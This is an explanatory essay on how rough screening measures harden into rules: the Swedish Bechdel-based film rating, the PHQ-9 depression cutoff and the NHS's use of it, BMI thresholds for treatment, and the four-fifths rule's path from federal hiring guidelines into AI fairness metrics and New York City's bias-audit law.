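Jan Holmberg, a film historian who headed the Ingmar Bergman Foundation, was the rating's most prominent critic. He told DW that openly feminist films by Chantal Akerman and Marguerite Duras would fail, while *Blue Is the Warmest Colour* passed despite sex scenes that some viewers considered pornographic. He also objected to treating cinema as a tool for social change, even change he would welcome.

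Holmberg also worried about state influence. He called it "naive" to think that support from such a powerful institute would not affect what people made. The critic Hynek Pallas predicted that film-makers who depended on state money would censor themselves. The rating was only weeks old, so neither could yet point to a film that had suffered.

The campaigners accepted much of the criticism about quality. Tejle called the rating "a little joke" and the lowest possible bar, and compared it to the information cinemas already give about violence. An A did not mean a film was good, or even free of sexism. Lisa Bergström, a critic at Swedish public radio, told AFP, as quoted in The Local, that "any kind of rubbish" could pass, but she welcomed the rating as a political statement. The film scholars Koivunen, Ryberg and Horak defended it in the *Guardian* as a provocation that worked. They argued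 that it directed viewers to films in which women talk to each other, and so challenged the industry to make more of them.

These replies answer the charge that the campaigners mistook the test for a measure of quality, but they are a weaker defence of the seal itself. Tejle wanted audiences to notice a pattern across films, but the cinemas printed the results on posters for individual films, and the test is least reliable when applied to a single film. A notice in the foyer giving the share of the year's films that passed would have shown the pattern more accurately, though it probably would not have received worldwide news coverage.

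The argument soon became part of a wider one about Swedish film policy. *After the A-rating mo(ve)ment* (Stigsdotter, 2022) connects criticism of the rating with criticism of the Film Institute, since both treat counting as opposed to quality. The institute was trying to divide its production support equally between men and women by 2020. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2019) took the acclaim for Swedish women film-makers as proof that a country can achieve equality without compromising quality. That acclaim is evidence about funding more women directors but provides little evidence about the Bechdel test.

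Even the director count was an unstable measure of progress. Ryberg (2020), in *Promoting the Image of Gender Equality in Swedish Film*, reports that women received 65% of the institute's commissioner-awarded grants for fiction features in 2016, a figure that made Sweden famous, but only 23% in 2017 and 33% in 2018. In 2016, no film by a woman received the institute's support for films with strong box-office potential. But Ryberg also argues that the institute was just as biased when it gave most of its money to men in the name of quality.

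### Replacement tests

Critics and fans have proposed many alternatives, most of which require more than a conversation. A film passes the Mako Mori test, named after a character in *Pacific Rim*, if a woman has her own story that does not exist to support a man's. GLAAD's Vito Russo test requires an LGBTQ character whose removal would significantly affect the plot. These tests come closer to measuring what people care about, but they require more judgement, so viewers are more likely to disagree.

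Institutions adopted a few alternatives to the Bechdel test. In 2014 the Bath Film Festival in England introduced the F-Rating, initially for films that were directed or written by a woman, had strong female leads, or focused on women's issues. Women and Hollywood reported in 2016 that the Chavez Perez test was being introduced in Sweden. A film passes if two minority characters talk about something other than crime, and only 10% of Swedish films passed in 2013.

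Funders that tie money to gender mostly count the people who make a film rather than apply the Bechdel test. France's national film centre began paying a 15% bonus in 2019 to eligible films with women in key production roles, and Italy gives extra points to films directed by women, as Eurimages notes in its strategy. The British and Norwegian film institutes have adopted broader diversity standards. A funder can check a contract to see who directed a film, but to apply the Bechdel test someone has to read the script and decide what counts as a conversation.

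## How do clinical cutoffs become rules for diagnosis and payment?

Researchers have checked the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire against long diagnostic interviews for tens of thousands of people, so its errors are unusually well known. Health services have nevertheless used its cutoff of 10 for purposes that its developers never tested. Similarly, body mass index began as a statistic about populations and now helps decide who gets surgery or a weight-loss drug.

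### Nine questions and a cutoff of 10

Patients filling in the PHQ-9 report how often nine problems have bothered them over the past two weeks. Two of them, low mood and loss of interest or pleasure, are the core symptoms of depression. The others concern sleep, tiredness, appetite, feelings of failure, concentration, unusually slow or restless movement, and thoughts of death or self-harm. Each answer scores 0 for "not at all", 1 for "several days", 2 for "more than half the days" or 3 for "nearly every day", so the total runs from 0 to 27.

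A clinician can read the answers in two ways. The stricter way follows the American diagnostic manual and requires at least five symptoms on more than half the days, including one of the two core symptoms. The quicker way is to add up the points, regardless of which symptoms they came from. Someone who sleeps badly, feels tired, eats poorly and can't concentrate nearly every day, as many parents of newborns might, scores 12 without either core symptom.

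Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams gave the PHQ-9 questionnaire to 6,000 patients at American clinics (*The PHQ-9*, 2001). They set cutoffs at 5, 10, 15 and 20, partly because clinicians would find those numbers easy to remember. Other cutoffs made no noticeable difference to how closely the scores tracked patients' health and daily functioning.

To check the scores against diagnoses, mental health professionals interviewed 580 of the patients by telephone within 48 hours, without knowing their scores. The table shows what they found. The last column is calculated from the others.

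| PHQ-9 score | Major depression | Milder depressive disorder | No depressive disorder | Share with major depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 1 | 8 | 348 | 0.3% |
| 5–9 | 4 | 23 | 93 | 3% |
| 10–14 | 8 | 17 | 23 | 17% |
| 15–19 | 14 | 14 | 8 | 39% |
| 20–27 | 14 | 3 | 2 | 74% |

A cutoff of 10 flagged 36 of the 41 patients with major depression and did not flag 472 of the 539 without it, so sensitivity and specificity were both 88%. But of the 103 patients flagged, 36 had major depression, 34 had a milder depressive disorder and 33 had no depressive disorder. Whether the 34 patients with a milder disorder count as false alarms depends on what the clinic is screening for.

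Kroenke and colleagues called scores from 10 to 14 a "gray zone". A patient in that range was much more likely not to have major depression than to have it, while a patient who scored 20 or more probably had it. A yes-or-no cutoff at 10 puts both patients in the same category. Clinics around the world would adopt the cutoff, but the sample included only 41 patients with major depression, so the true sensitivity could plausibly have been anywhere from about 74% to 95%.

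The drug company Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, paid for the questionnaire's development and held the copyright. A company that sells a treatment benefits from a test that finds more patients, which is a reason to have the test checked independently.

### What the larger studies found

*Accuracy of Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) for screening to detect major depression* (Levis, Benedetti and Thombs, 2019) pooled the individual records of 17,357 people from 58 studies. Earlier reviews had relied on published results, and some studies seem to have published results only for the cutoffs that made the test look good. In a 2015 review, sensitivity appeared to rise at some points as the cutoff rose. This can't happen within a single group of patients, because a higher cutoff can't flag any cases that a lower one missed.

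With the full records, a cutoff of 10 had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 85% in the 29 studies that used semistructured interviews, in which a trained clinician can ask follow-up questions and use judgement. Sensitivity was only 70% in studies that used fully scripted interviews, which a layperson can read out, and 77% in studies that used the MINI, a very short scripted interview. Levis and colleagues suspect that scripted interviews lead to a diagnosis of depression in some people with few symptoms. If so, some of the people the PHQ-9 appeared to miss did not have depression.

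A 2021 update by Negeri, Levis and colleagues, *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, covered 100 studies and 44,503 people. Against semistructured interviews, a cutoff of 10 again had the highest combined sensitivity and specificity, at 85% each. Against either kind of scripted interview, the best cutoff was 8. Even in medicine, the right cutoff depends partly on which interview researchers treat as the correct diagnosis.

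Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have major depression, and the 2019 figures hold:

- Of the 100 with depression, 88% score 10 or more, which gives 88 correct flags and 12 false passes.
- Of the 900 without it, 15% score 10 or more, which gives 135 false alarms.
- The clinic flags 223 people in all, and 88 ÷ 223 = 39% of them are depressed.

Of the 777 people who pass, only 12 are depressed.

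Choosing the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity involves a judgement about harm. In this clinic, one percentage point of sensitivity represents one depressed person and one point of specificity represents nine people without depression, so adding the two treats one missed case as being as bad as nine false alarms. That may be sensible if a false alarm leads to a ten-minute conversation, and unwise if it leads to months of unnecessary medication. Levis and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether a cutoff of 10 would do patients the most good, because no trial has compared cutoffs.

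### Counting flags as cases

The same arithmetic causes a different error when researchers use the PHQ-9 to estimate how common depression is. In the invented clinic, 22% of people score 10 or more, though only 10% are depressed. *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020) checks for this error in 44 studies in which 9,242 people completed both the questionnaire and a semistructured interview. On average, 24.6% scored 10 or more, while the interviews found major depression in 12.1%.

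A higher cutoff doesn't solve the problem. A cutoff of 14 gave the closest match on average, but its errors varied so much between studies that researchers running a new study could expect their result to be wrong by up to about 14 percentage points in either direction, and they couldn't know beforehand which way to correct it.

Researchers still often use screening questionnaires to estimate how common depression is, because interviewing thousands of people is expensive. Levis and colleagues cite a check of 19 studies described in their titles as estimates of how common depression was, 89% of which had used only a screening questionnaire. Brett Thombs, one of Levis's colleagues, told Psychiatric News that many people already can't get the mental health care they need, and that there is no need to exaggerate the numbers to show it.

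### Paying family doctors to record a score

In April 2006 the UK began paying family doctors to measure the severity of depression with a questionnaire when they started treating a newly diagnosed patient. The payments came through the Quality and Outcomes Framework, a scheme that rewards practices for meeting set indicators. Doctors could choose between the PHQ-9, the depression part of the HADS questionnaire, and a third, longer questionnaire. According to the National Elf Service's *Lack of evidence to support QOF incentives for assessing depression severity*, a second indicator rewarded them for measuring severity again some weeks later.

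Guidelines recommended different treatment for mild and more severe depression, but doctors' impressions of severity often disagreed with validated questionnaires. It was therefore reasonable to think that seeing a questionnaire score might lead doctors to prescribe less to patients with mild depression and do more for those with severe depression.

The payment changed what doctors recorded. Kendrick, Dowrick and colleagues report in *Management of depression in UK general practice* that practices across the UK used a questionnaire in 81% of diagnosed cases in the first year and 91% in the second. They then examined the records of 2,294 patients at 38 practices to see whether the scores were related to treatment.

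At first sight, doctors' treatment decisions followed patients' PHQ-9 scores. Doctors prescribed an antidepressant to 27% of patients scoring below 5, 49% of those scoring 5 to 9, and 86% of those scoring 10 or more. Referrals to counsellors and other specialists also rose with the score, from 13% to 25%.

But the two main questionnaires disagreed about who needed treatment, and the doctors seem to have ignored the disagreement:

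| | PHQ-9 | HADS |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assessed | 1,658 | 584 |
| In the "moderate to severe" band | 83.5% | 55.6% |
| Prescribed an antidepressant | 79.0% | 79.5% |
| Referred to specialist services | 23.7% | 20.4% |

If doctors had treated according to the bands, patients who took the PHQ-9 would have received far more prescriptions than those who took HADS. The most likely explanation is that doctors relied mainly on their own judgement, which happened to agree with high scores, and filled in the questionnaire as well. Fewer of the patients who took HADS were elderly or physically ill, but Kendrick and colleagues mention earlier research in which the same patients completed both questionnaires, and the PHQ-9 also put more of them in the moderate to severe band.

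Treatment also varied with where patients lived and what other illnesses they had. Among patients who took the PHQ-9, the odds of getting an antidepressant were about five times as high in Southampton as in Liverpool, after adjustment for severity and other factors. Southampton had longer waiting lists for counselling at the time, so its doctors may have had little else to offer. Patients with diabetes or heart disease were less likely to get a prescription, even though the payment scheme encouraged practices to screen them for depression.

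Nothing in these records suggests that doctors raised scores to reach the cutoff. The scores were roughly normally distributed around an average of 15.5, although the researchers did not test for manipulation. Doctors also had no financial reason to inflate scores, because the scheme paid for completing a questionnaire whatever the result. Antidepressant manufacturers funded the study, and two of its authors sat on the panel that had recommended the payments. Neither interest would lead us to expect a finding that doctors took so little notice of the questionnaires' categories.

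*Patients' and doctors' views on depression severity questionnaires*, an interview study in the same 38 practices, found that the 24 patients generally liked the questionnaires, while the 34 doctors were cautious about whether they were valid or useful. Patients may have valued the questionnaires as evidence that the doctor was taking them seriously, a benefit that accuracy figures don't measure.

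A later systematic review found only eight relevant studies, and only one resembled a randomised trial. According to The Practitioner's *Should we abandon the PHQ-9?* (2013), the review concluded that the benefit to patients was uncertain and that the indicators should be removed. The payments ended in 2013, according to *Patient-reported outcome measures for monitoring primary care patients with depression*, which describes a small trial of repeated questionnaires. By then the health service had paid for the measurement for seven years without good evidence that it helped. A full trial followed the small one. Its results, published in 2024, showed no significant difference in depressive symptoms after 12 weeks, though patients in the questionnaire group reported a slightly better quality of life at 26 weeks.

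### Recovery as a score below 10

England's talking-therapy service for anxiety and depression, now called NHS Talking Therapies, uses the cutoff to measure recovery. Patients complete questionnaires at every session. A patient counts as a "case" at the start if they score 10 or more on the PHQ-9 or 8 or more on an anxiety questionnaire, and as recovered if they finish treatment below both cutoffs. For years the national target was for half of all patients who started as cases to recover.

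Under this definition, a patient who goes from 10 to 9 on the PHQ-9 can count as recovered, while one who goes from 27 to 11 can't. Yet the first change may mean nothing. When Kroenke's team compared patients' answers with those they gave by telephone up to two days later, the correlation was 0.84. If scores vary as much as they did among Kendrick's patients, with a standard deviation of 6 points, that correlation implies a typical error of

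6 × √(1 − 0.84) = 2.4 points

in a single score. A drop of one point is well within that error.

The service also reports "reliable recovery", which partly addresses this problem. To count, a patient must cross the cutoff and improve by more than measurement error is likely to explain, which means at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the anxiety questionnaire. From 2024, NHS England set a national target of 48% for reliable recovery. This measure excludes the patient who moved from 10 to 9, but the one who improved by 16 points still doesn't count as recovered.

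Neither measure shows what the therapy achieved. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, so many would score lower a few months later even without treatment. Patients may also give more favourable answers on a questionnaire for their own therapist than in an interview with a stranger. The psychologist Michael Scott (2018) interviewed 90 people who had used the service and judged that only 9% had fully recovered from their disorder. All of them were pursuing personal injury claims, which gave them a reason to stay ill, so they are a poor guide to other patients. But the gap between 9% and roughly 50% is wide enough to justify regular independent interviews with a sample of ordinary patients.

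### Body mass index and the line at 25

Body mass index (BMI) is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. In the 1830s the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet noticed that adults' weight rises roughly with the square of their height. He wanted to describe the average person, not to diagnose anyone. In 1972 the American physiologist Ancel Keys and colleagues compared several formulas for relative weight in over 7,400 men from five countries. They found that Quetelet's formula tracked body fat at least as well as the others, and they named it the body mass index.

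From 1985, American health authorities classified men as overweight at a BMI of 27.8 or more and women at 27.3 or more. These cutoffs came from the distribution of weights in a survey, and only 15% of Americans in their twenties exceeded them. In June 1998 the National Institutes of Health lowered the cutoff to 25 for both sexes, matching the World Health Organization's definition. For a man 1.75 metres tall, the cutoff fell from 85 kilograms to 77.

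In *Changing Disease Definitions*, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin (1999) used survey data to estimate the effect of lowering the cutoff for overweight, taking a body mass index of 27 as the old cutoff. The change raised the number of American adults classified as overweight from about 71 million to 100 million, without any change in their weight.

Researchers still disagree about whether those people were at risk. Katherine Flegal and colleagues (2013) pooled 97 studies and found that people with a BMI from 25 to 30 were about 6% less likely to die during the study than people of normal weight. A larger international analysis in the *Lancet* (2016) found the opposite. It excluded smokers, people with chronic disease and anyone who died in the first five years, because illness and smoking can cause weight loss before death. These exclusions are a good reason to prefer the second result,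 although they also make the sample less representative of the public. In both analyses, the difference in risk between people just above and just below a BMI of 25 is small.

BMI is also a proxy, because it can't distinguish fat from muscle or show where the fat is. Romero-Corral and colleagues (2008) compared it with measured body fat in 13,601 American adults. A BMI of 30, the usual line for obesity, had a specificity of 95% in men and 99% in women, but a sensitivity of only 36% in men and 49% in women. A BMI of 30 or more was therefore good evidence of excess fat, while a lower BMI was weak evidence that someone didn't have it. Missing people with excess fat was a more common error than classifying muscular people as obese, which is the error people usually complain about.

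### Access to surgery and drugs

A BMI threshold matters most when it decides who gets treatment. In 1991 an American expert panel recommended weight-loss surgery for people with a BMI of at least 40, or at least 35 with a serious related illness. Insurers adopted those thresholds in their rules. In 2022 the main professional societies for this surgery recommended it for people with a BMI of at least 35, with or without a related illness. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, still required a BMI of at least 35 and a related illness.

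England's health service began offering the weight-loss drug tirzepatide through family doctors in 2025. To qualify in the first year, a patient needed a BMI of at least 40 and four of five listed conditions, such as high blood pressure and sleep apnoea. The national body that assesses treatments had judged the drug worth paying for in patients with a BMI of at least 35 and one related condition. The stricter rule rationed a drug that millions of people could otherwise have claimed. The thresholds are 2.5 points lower for people from several ethnic backgrounds, including South Asian and Black African, because these groups develop related diseases at a lower BMI.

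A high BMI can also restrict access to treatment. Some local health bodies in England have made patients above a certain BMI lose weight or wait before a hip or knee replacement. National guidance advises doctors not to refuse a referral because of a patient's BMI. The same BMI can therefore qualify a patient for one treatment and delay another, though neither rule measures how much the patient would benefit.

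### The 2025 redefinition of obesity

In January 2025 a commission of the *Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology*, led by the surgeon Francesco Rubino, proposed making BMI a screening test again. Under its definition, a doctor first confirms that a patient has excess fat, either by measuring it directly or by adding a measurement such as waist size. The doctor can skip this step if the patient's BMI is over 40. Patients have "clinical obesity" if the fat is impairing their organs or limiting daily activities, and "preclinical obesity" if it is not. People in the second group need monitoring and perhaps preventive treatment, but the commission does not regard them as ill.

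More than 75 medical organisations endorsed the proposal. Some clinicians objected that the word "preclinical" would give insurers an excuse to refuse to cover treatment until patients had suffered damage. Others doubted that busy clinics would carry out the extra examinations. The commission's two steps follow the logic of screening well, but they sacrifice much of the low cost that made BMI attractive.

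When Lindsay Fourman and colleagues (2025) applied the new definition to about 301,000 participants in a large American health study, the share with obesity rose from 43% under the old definition to 69%, because many people with a BMI below 30 had large waist measurements. Only about half of those who met the new definition had clinical obesity. A health service that paid for everyone with "obesity" would spend much more, while one that paid only for clinical obesity would exclude some people who qualify today.

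Institutions have been slow to give up BMI cutoffs. The World Health Organization's first guideline on the new weight-loss drugs, published in December 2025, still defined adult obesity as a BMI of 30 or more. England's plan for tirzepatide widens access in stages through 2026 and beyond, and each stage sets a minimum BMI.

### Criteria for adopting a screening programme

Before a health service invites people to be screened, it can check the whole programme against published criteria, a safeguard that the readability laws and the Swedish film rating lacked. Wilson and Jungner's 1968 guide sets out ten principles, and only two concern the test, which should be suitable and acceptable to the public. The others require, for example, that the disease is important and well understood, that an accepted treatment exists, that there are enough facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and that doctors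 agree on whom to treat. The cost must also be reasonable relative to total medical spending, and finding cases must be a continuing process.

Later versions set a higher standard of evidence. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises British governments, wants evidence from high-quality randomised trials that a programme reduces illness or death. In 2018 a Canadian-led group condensed the many existing lists into twelve principles and added more on how to run a programme and check its results.

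The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, is quick, cheap and fairly accurate, but Negeri and colleagues note that neither the UK committee nor its Canadian counterpart recommends screening for depression. According to Levis and colleagues, the British and Canadian guidelines cite a lack of good trials showing that screened patients end up better off, as well as false alarms, overdiagnosis and the use of resources that other patients need. A more accurate questionnaire would not by itself show that screening helps patients.

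The US Preventive Services Task Force looked at much the same research and recommends screening. The disagreement is partly about which trials should count as evidence. In several trials that found a benefit, the screened patients also received extra support or treatment that the comparison group did not, so the benefit may have come from the extra care. Supporters reply that nobody proposes screening people without offering them care. But a health service that adds the questionnaire without paying for the care has no reason to expect the same results.

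The criteria apply only to screening programmes, not to every use of a screening test. The British payments for severity scores started through changes to family doctors' contracts, so nobody had to show in a trial that recording a score would help patients before the payments began.

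## How did the four-fifths rule get from federal guidelines into AI bias audits?

American civil rights agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in the 1970s to help choose which employers to investigate. As with a score of 10 on the PHQ-9, a bad result was only a reason to look more closely. Software developers later treated the rule as a definition of discrimination. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that rely on certain hiring software to publish the ratio behind the rule, but the city sets no pass mark and few employers seem to publish anything.

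### How the rule works

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer selects. The group's impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, and a ratio below four-fifths, or 80%, signals possible adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* gives the example of an employer that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio is 67 ÷ 90 = 74%, so the employer fails the test.

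Adverse impact, which lawyers also call disparate impact, occurs when an employer applies the same standard to everyone but it excludes one group disproportionately. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that even unintentional adverse impact can violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination. The power company had required a high-school education and a passing score on a general intelligence test, neither of which had much to do with performance in the jobs. An employer can defend such a requirement by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

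### From a California panel to the Uniform Guidelines

In 1971, California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled a panel of 32 professionals to advise it on employment tests. The resulting guidelines, which the state published in October 1972, contain the earliest official mention of the 80% figure. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) found no official explanation for the figure. They quote an anecdotal account in which one camp wanted 70%, another wanted 90%, and the panel compromised on 80%.

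According to the same account, the panel would have preferred a proper statistical test but knew that the officials enforcing the guidelines could not carry one out. It therefore settled on a sensible two-stage design. Every employer faced the simple ratio first, and only those that failed to stay above 80% needed a test of whether the difference was statistically significant.

Federal officials soon borrowed the idea. A 1974 memo from the office that supervised government contractors made the ratio a trigger for further scrutiny. In 1978, four agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which gave the federal government a common approach. One of the four agencies was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. Its chair, Eleanor Holmes Norton, said it had to prioritise because it faced up to 80,000 investigations a year.

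The agencies were open about how crude the rule was. In a set of questions and answers on the Guidelines, they called it a "rule of thumb" that was "not intended as a legal definition". The Guidelines also list exceptions in both directions:

- A ratio above 80% can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying.
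- A ratio below 80% may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if a special recruitment drive has brought in an unusual set of applicants.

The agencies also said that the rule was not for resolving individual complaints.

### Why employers cared about 80%

The four-fifths rule was a rule of thumb for officials, but it mattered to employers because failing it could mean having to validate a hiring test, which involves producing evidence that the test measures or predicts what the job requires. The Guidelines require validation only if a test has an adverse impact.

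Validation is expensive and technical. Of the three recognised kinds of study, the one that compares test scores with performance at work requires an employer to document 34 "essential" items, and the other two require 19 and 25. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which considers the requirement unlawful, gives these counts in its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Raghavan and Kim don't share that view of the law, but they agree that the cost gave employers a strong incentive to avoid scrutiny in the first place.

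The exemption makes sense for an agency with too few investigators, but it also covers selection methods that measure nothing about the job. An employer with enough applicants could choose staff by lottery and have a ratio close to 1. A test that predicts performance well might fail the rule, and the employer would then have to prove the test's value. Only a validation study can show whether a test is any good, because the ratio just measures how evenly the test selects people from different groups.

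### Two firms with the same ratio

Raghavan and Kim use two invented firms to show that the rule ignores sample size. Both select 30% of men and 20% of women, so both have a ratio of 0.67. Firm 1 hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, while Firm 2 hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. If Firm 2 gave one man's job to a woman, it would have hired 2 men and 3 women, and the rule would indicate adverse impact against men. The same change at Firm 1 would raise its ratio only to 0.72, which would still indicate adverse impact against women.

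Firm 2 can't pass because it has five jobs and equal numbers of male and female applicants. The most even split possible is three to two, which gives a ratio of 0.67. To see how much size matters, suppose employers of different sizes picked their staff by lottery. The table adds a third, larger firm with the same selection rates.

| Applicants of each sex | Men hired | Women hired | Impact ratio | Chance that a lottery for the same jobs would fail the rule |
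|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 100% |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | about 40% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 0.67 | under 1% |

For small employers, then, most of the rule's flags could easily be false alarms. Even Firm 1's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a lottery would produce a gap at least that wide about 14% of the time, and statisticians commonly use a 5% cutoff.

Very large employers have the opposite problem. Suppose a company has 10,000 applicants of each sex and selects 30% of the men and 27% of the women. Its ratio is 0.9, which passes comfortably, but women got 300 fewer jobs than men. A lottery would produce a gap that wide less than once in 100,000 tries. The rule's sensitivity and specificity both depend on the number of applicants, which the ratio doesn't include. The exceptions in the Guidelines cover both situations, but they don't help people who apply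 the rule without reading them.

### How courts treat the rule

A disparate-impact case has three steps. The plaintiffs must first show that a particular practice disproportionately excludes a group. The employer can then justify the practice. If it succeeds, the plaintiffs can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less impact. The four-fifths rule can help only with the first step, and courts don't depend on it even there. In 1988 the Supreme Court said the rule "has not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts".

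Judges usually prefer tests of statistical significance. They have accepted low ratios as sufficient evidence in some cases and rejected them in others, particularly when the samples were small. Courts can also find a disparate impact when the ratio is above 80%. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a hair test that the city's police department used to detect drugs. About 1.3% of black officers and 0.3% of white officers tested positive, so the pass rates were 98.7% and 99.7%, and the impact ratio was 0.99. The court found a disparate impact because the difference was statistically significant, so the city had to justify the test.

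Some enforcement agencies have also moved away from the rule. Watkins and Chen point out that the contractor office, whose predecessor wrote the 1974 memo, no longer mentions the rule in its compliance manual. They attribute this kind of change to the spread of statistical knowledge and computing, both of which were scarce in 1978. Officials no longer have the practical problem that led California to put a crude ratio first.

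### How the caveats disappeared in software

Computer scientists took up the rule just as it was becoming less important in law. In 2015, Feldman and colleagues defined a data set as having "disparate impact" if the rate of good outcomes for one group is 80% or less of the rate for the majority group. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022), an earlier version of Watkins and Chen's paper of the same name, shows how the Guidelines' wording has to change to produce this definition.

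| What changed | In the Guidelines | In the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the result | Federal agencies will generally regard it as evidence | It defines disparate impact |
| Decisions covered | Hiring, promotion and similar decisions | Any decision with a good and a bad outcome |
| Groups | Each race, sex or ethnic group | Any characteristic that divides people in two |
| Basis for comparison | The group selected most often | The majority group |
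| Where the figures come from | An employer's actual applicants, judged in context | Whatever data set the developer supplies |

The first change does the most damage. It removes the exceptions and the employer's chance to justify the practice, so a ratio that once prompted an investigation now determines the outcome. It also encourages developers to believe, wrongly, that a model scoring above 0.8 complies with the law.

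The second change makes the result depend on which outcome the developer counts. In the Boston case, the same drug test results give a ratio of 0.99 for passing, but for failing, the white officers' rate is less than a quarter of the black officers' rate. The selection rate has an obvious meaning in hiring, but a developer predicting crime or loan defaults has to decide what counts as a good outcome, and the 80% cutoff was not designed for that choice.

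Dividing everyone into two groups can hide a disparity. An employer might select 30% of white applicants, 36% of applicants from one minority and 15% from another minority of the same size. If a developer combines the minorities, their joint rate is 25.5%, or 0.85 of the white rate. Under the Guidelines, the second minority would have a ratio of 15 ÷ 36 = 0.42.

Because the metric compares selection rates against the majority's, it detects disparities only when the majority is favored. If most applicants are men and a tool selects 20% of them but 30% of the women, the metric is 1.5, which counts as no disparate impact. The original rule gives men a ratio of 0.67, below the 0.8 threshold. Title VII protects men and women alike, so the metric misses a disparity covered by both the law and the original rule.

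Watkins and Chen describe how the metric then spread through popular fairness toolkits, the free software that developers use to check their models. IBM's AI Fairness 360, for example, includes a measure called "disparate impact" that divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by another's. The calculation is harmless, but its name can mislead a developer who has never read the Guidelines into thinking the result is a legal finding.

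Developers need some way to check a model before anyone uses it, and Raghavan and Kim accept that comparing selection rates can help reveal discrimination once it is in use. They are more worried about developers who build a model to achieve a particular ratio. During development, a developer can still collect better data or check whether the model is less accurate for some groups, but a good ratio may make that work seem unnecessary.

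In 2023 the EEOC tried to restore the caveats about the four-fifths rule in *Assessing Adverse Impact in Software Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, which explained how Title VII applies to automated hiring tools. According to Raghavan and Kim, the document repeated that the rule is only a rule of thumb, is not always appropriate and is no substitute for a test of statistical significance. The EEOC removed the document from its website in early 2025, after the change of administration.

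### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. The law applies to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city.

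The auditor has to calculate impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, such as Hispanic women. The city compares each category's selection rate with the highest one, as the Guidelines do, which makes the law closer to the original rule than the software metric is. But neither the law nor the city's rules include the 80% cutoff. Under the law, an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 as long as it publishes the figure.

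Because the law sets no pass mark, it doesn't turn a rule of thumb into a legal limit, as the software wrongly did. But this also means that nothing follows automatically from an audit. The law has no second stage for examining tools with low ratios, so that job falls to applicants, journalists and lawyers. The required audit also doesn't test whether the tool predicts performance at work.

Some tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, which can be a poor guide to who gets the job. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, the ratio at that stage is 0.25, but the audit need not report this figure.

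Auditors may also exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data from the ratios. There is a good statistical reason for this, as Firm 2 shows, but when they do, the smallest groups have no published ratio, no matter how the tool treats them.

### How many employers publish an audit?

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 13 notices to candidates and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

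The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. An employer can decide that its recruiters exercise enough judgement to put the tool outside the law, and it doesn't have to publish that decision. Someone looking at the website can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance".

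The high ratios are hard to interpret for the same reason. They may mean that hiring software is mostly even-handed, but an employer that expects a bad result also has good reason to stay out of the scheme. A low published ratio could help rejected applicants sue under federal law, while the city's fine for a first violation is at most $500. The published audits are therefore a self-selected sample and provide little evidence about tools without published audits.

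Gerchick and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, assembled a larger collection of 116 audits. They searched for audits wherever they could find them instead of starting from a fixed list of employers, so the larger number doesn't mean that compliance had improved. Their collection is more useful for studying what the audits contain, and one of the main problems they examine is missing demographic data. Applicants don't have to state their sex or race, so auditors often lack this information for many of the people a tool has assessed. Auditors must report how many people they left out of the ratios for this reason.

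An invented case shows how much this can matter. Of 1,000 applicants, 300 say they are men, 300 say they are women and 400 don't answer. The tool selects 90 of the known men and 75 of the known women, so the published ratio is 25% ÷ 30% = 0.83. It also selects 100 of the 400 people who didn't answer. Suppose these 400 are in fact half men and half women:

- If 70 of the 100 are men, the true rates are 32% for men and 21% for women, and the ratio for women is 0.66.
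- If 70 of the 100 are women, the true rates are 24% for men and 29% for women, and men are now the group with the lower rate, at 0.83.

The published figure fits both possibilities equally well. A larger sample wouldn't solve the problem if the people who decline to answer differ from those who answer.

The city's enforcement has also been weak, according to a December 2025 audit by State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and had received only two. Applicants who never see a notice may not know that software assessed them, and so have no reason to complain. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

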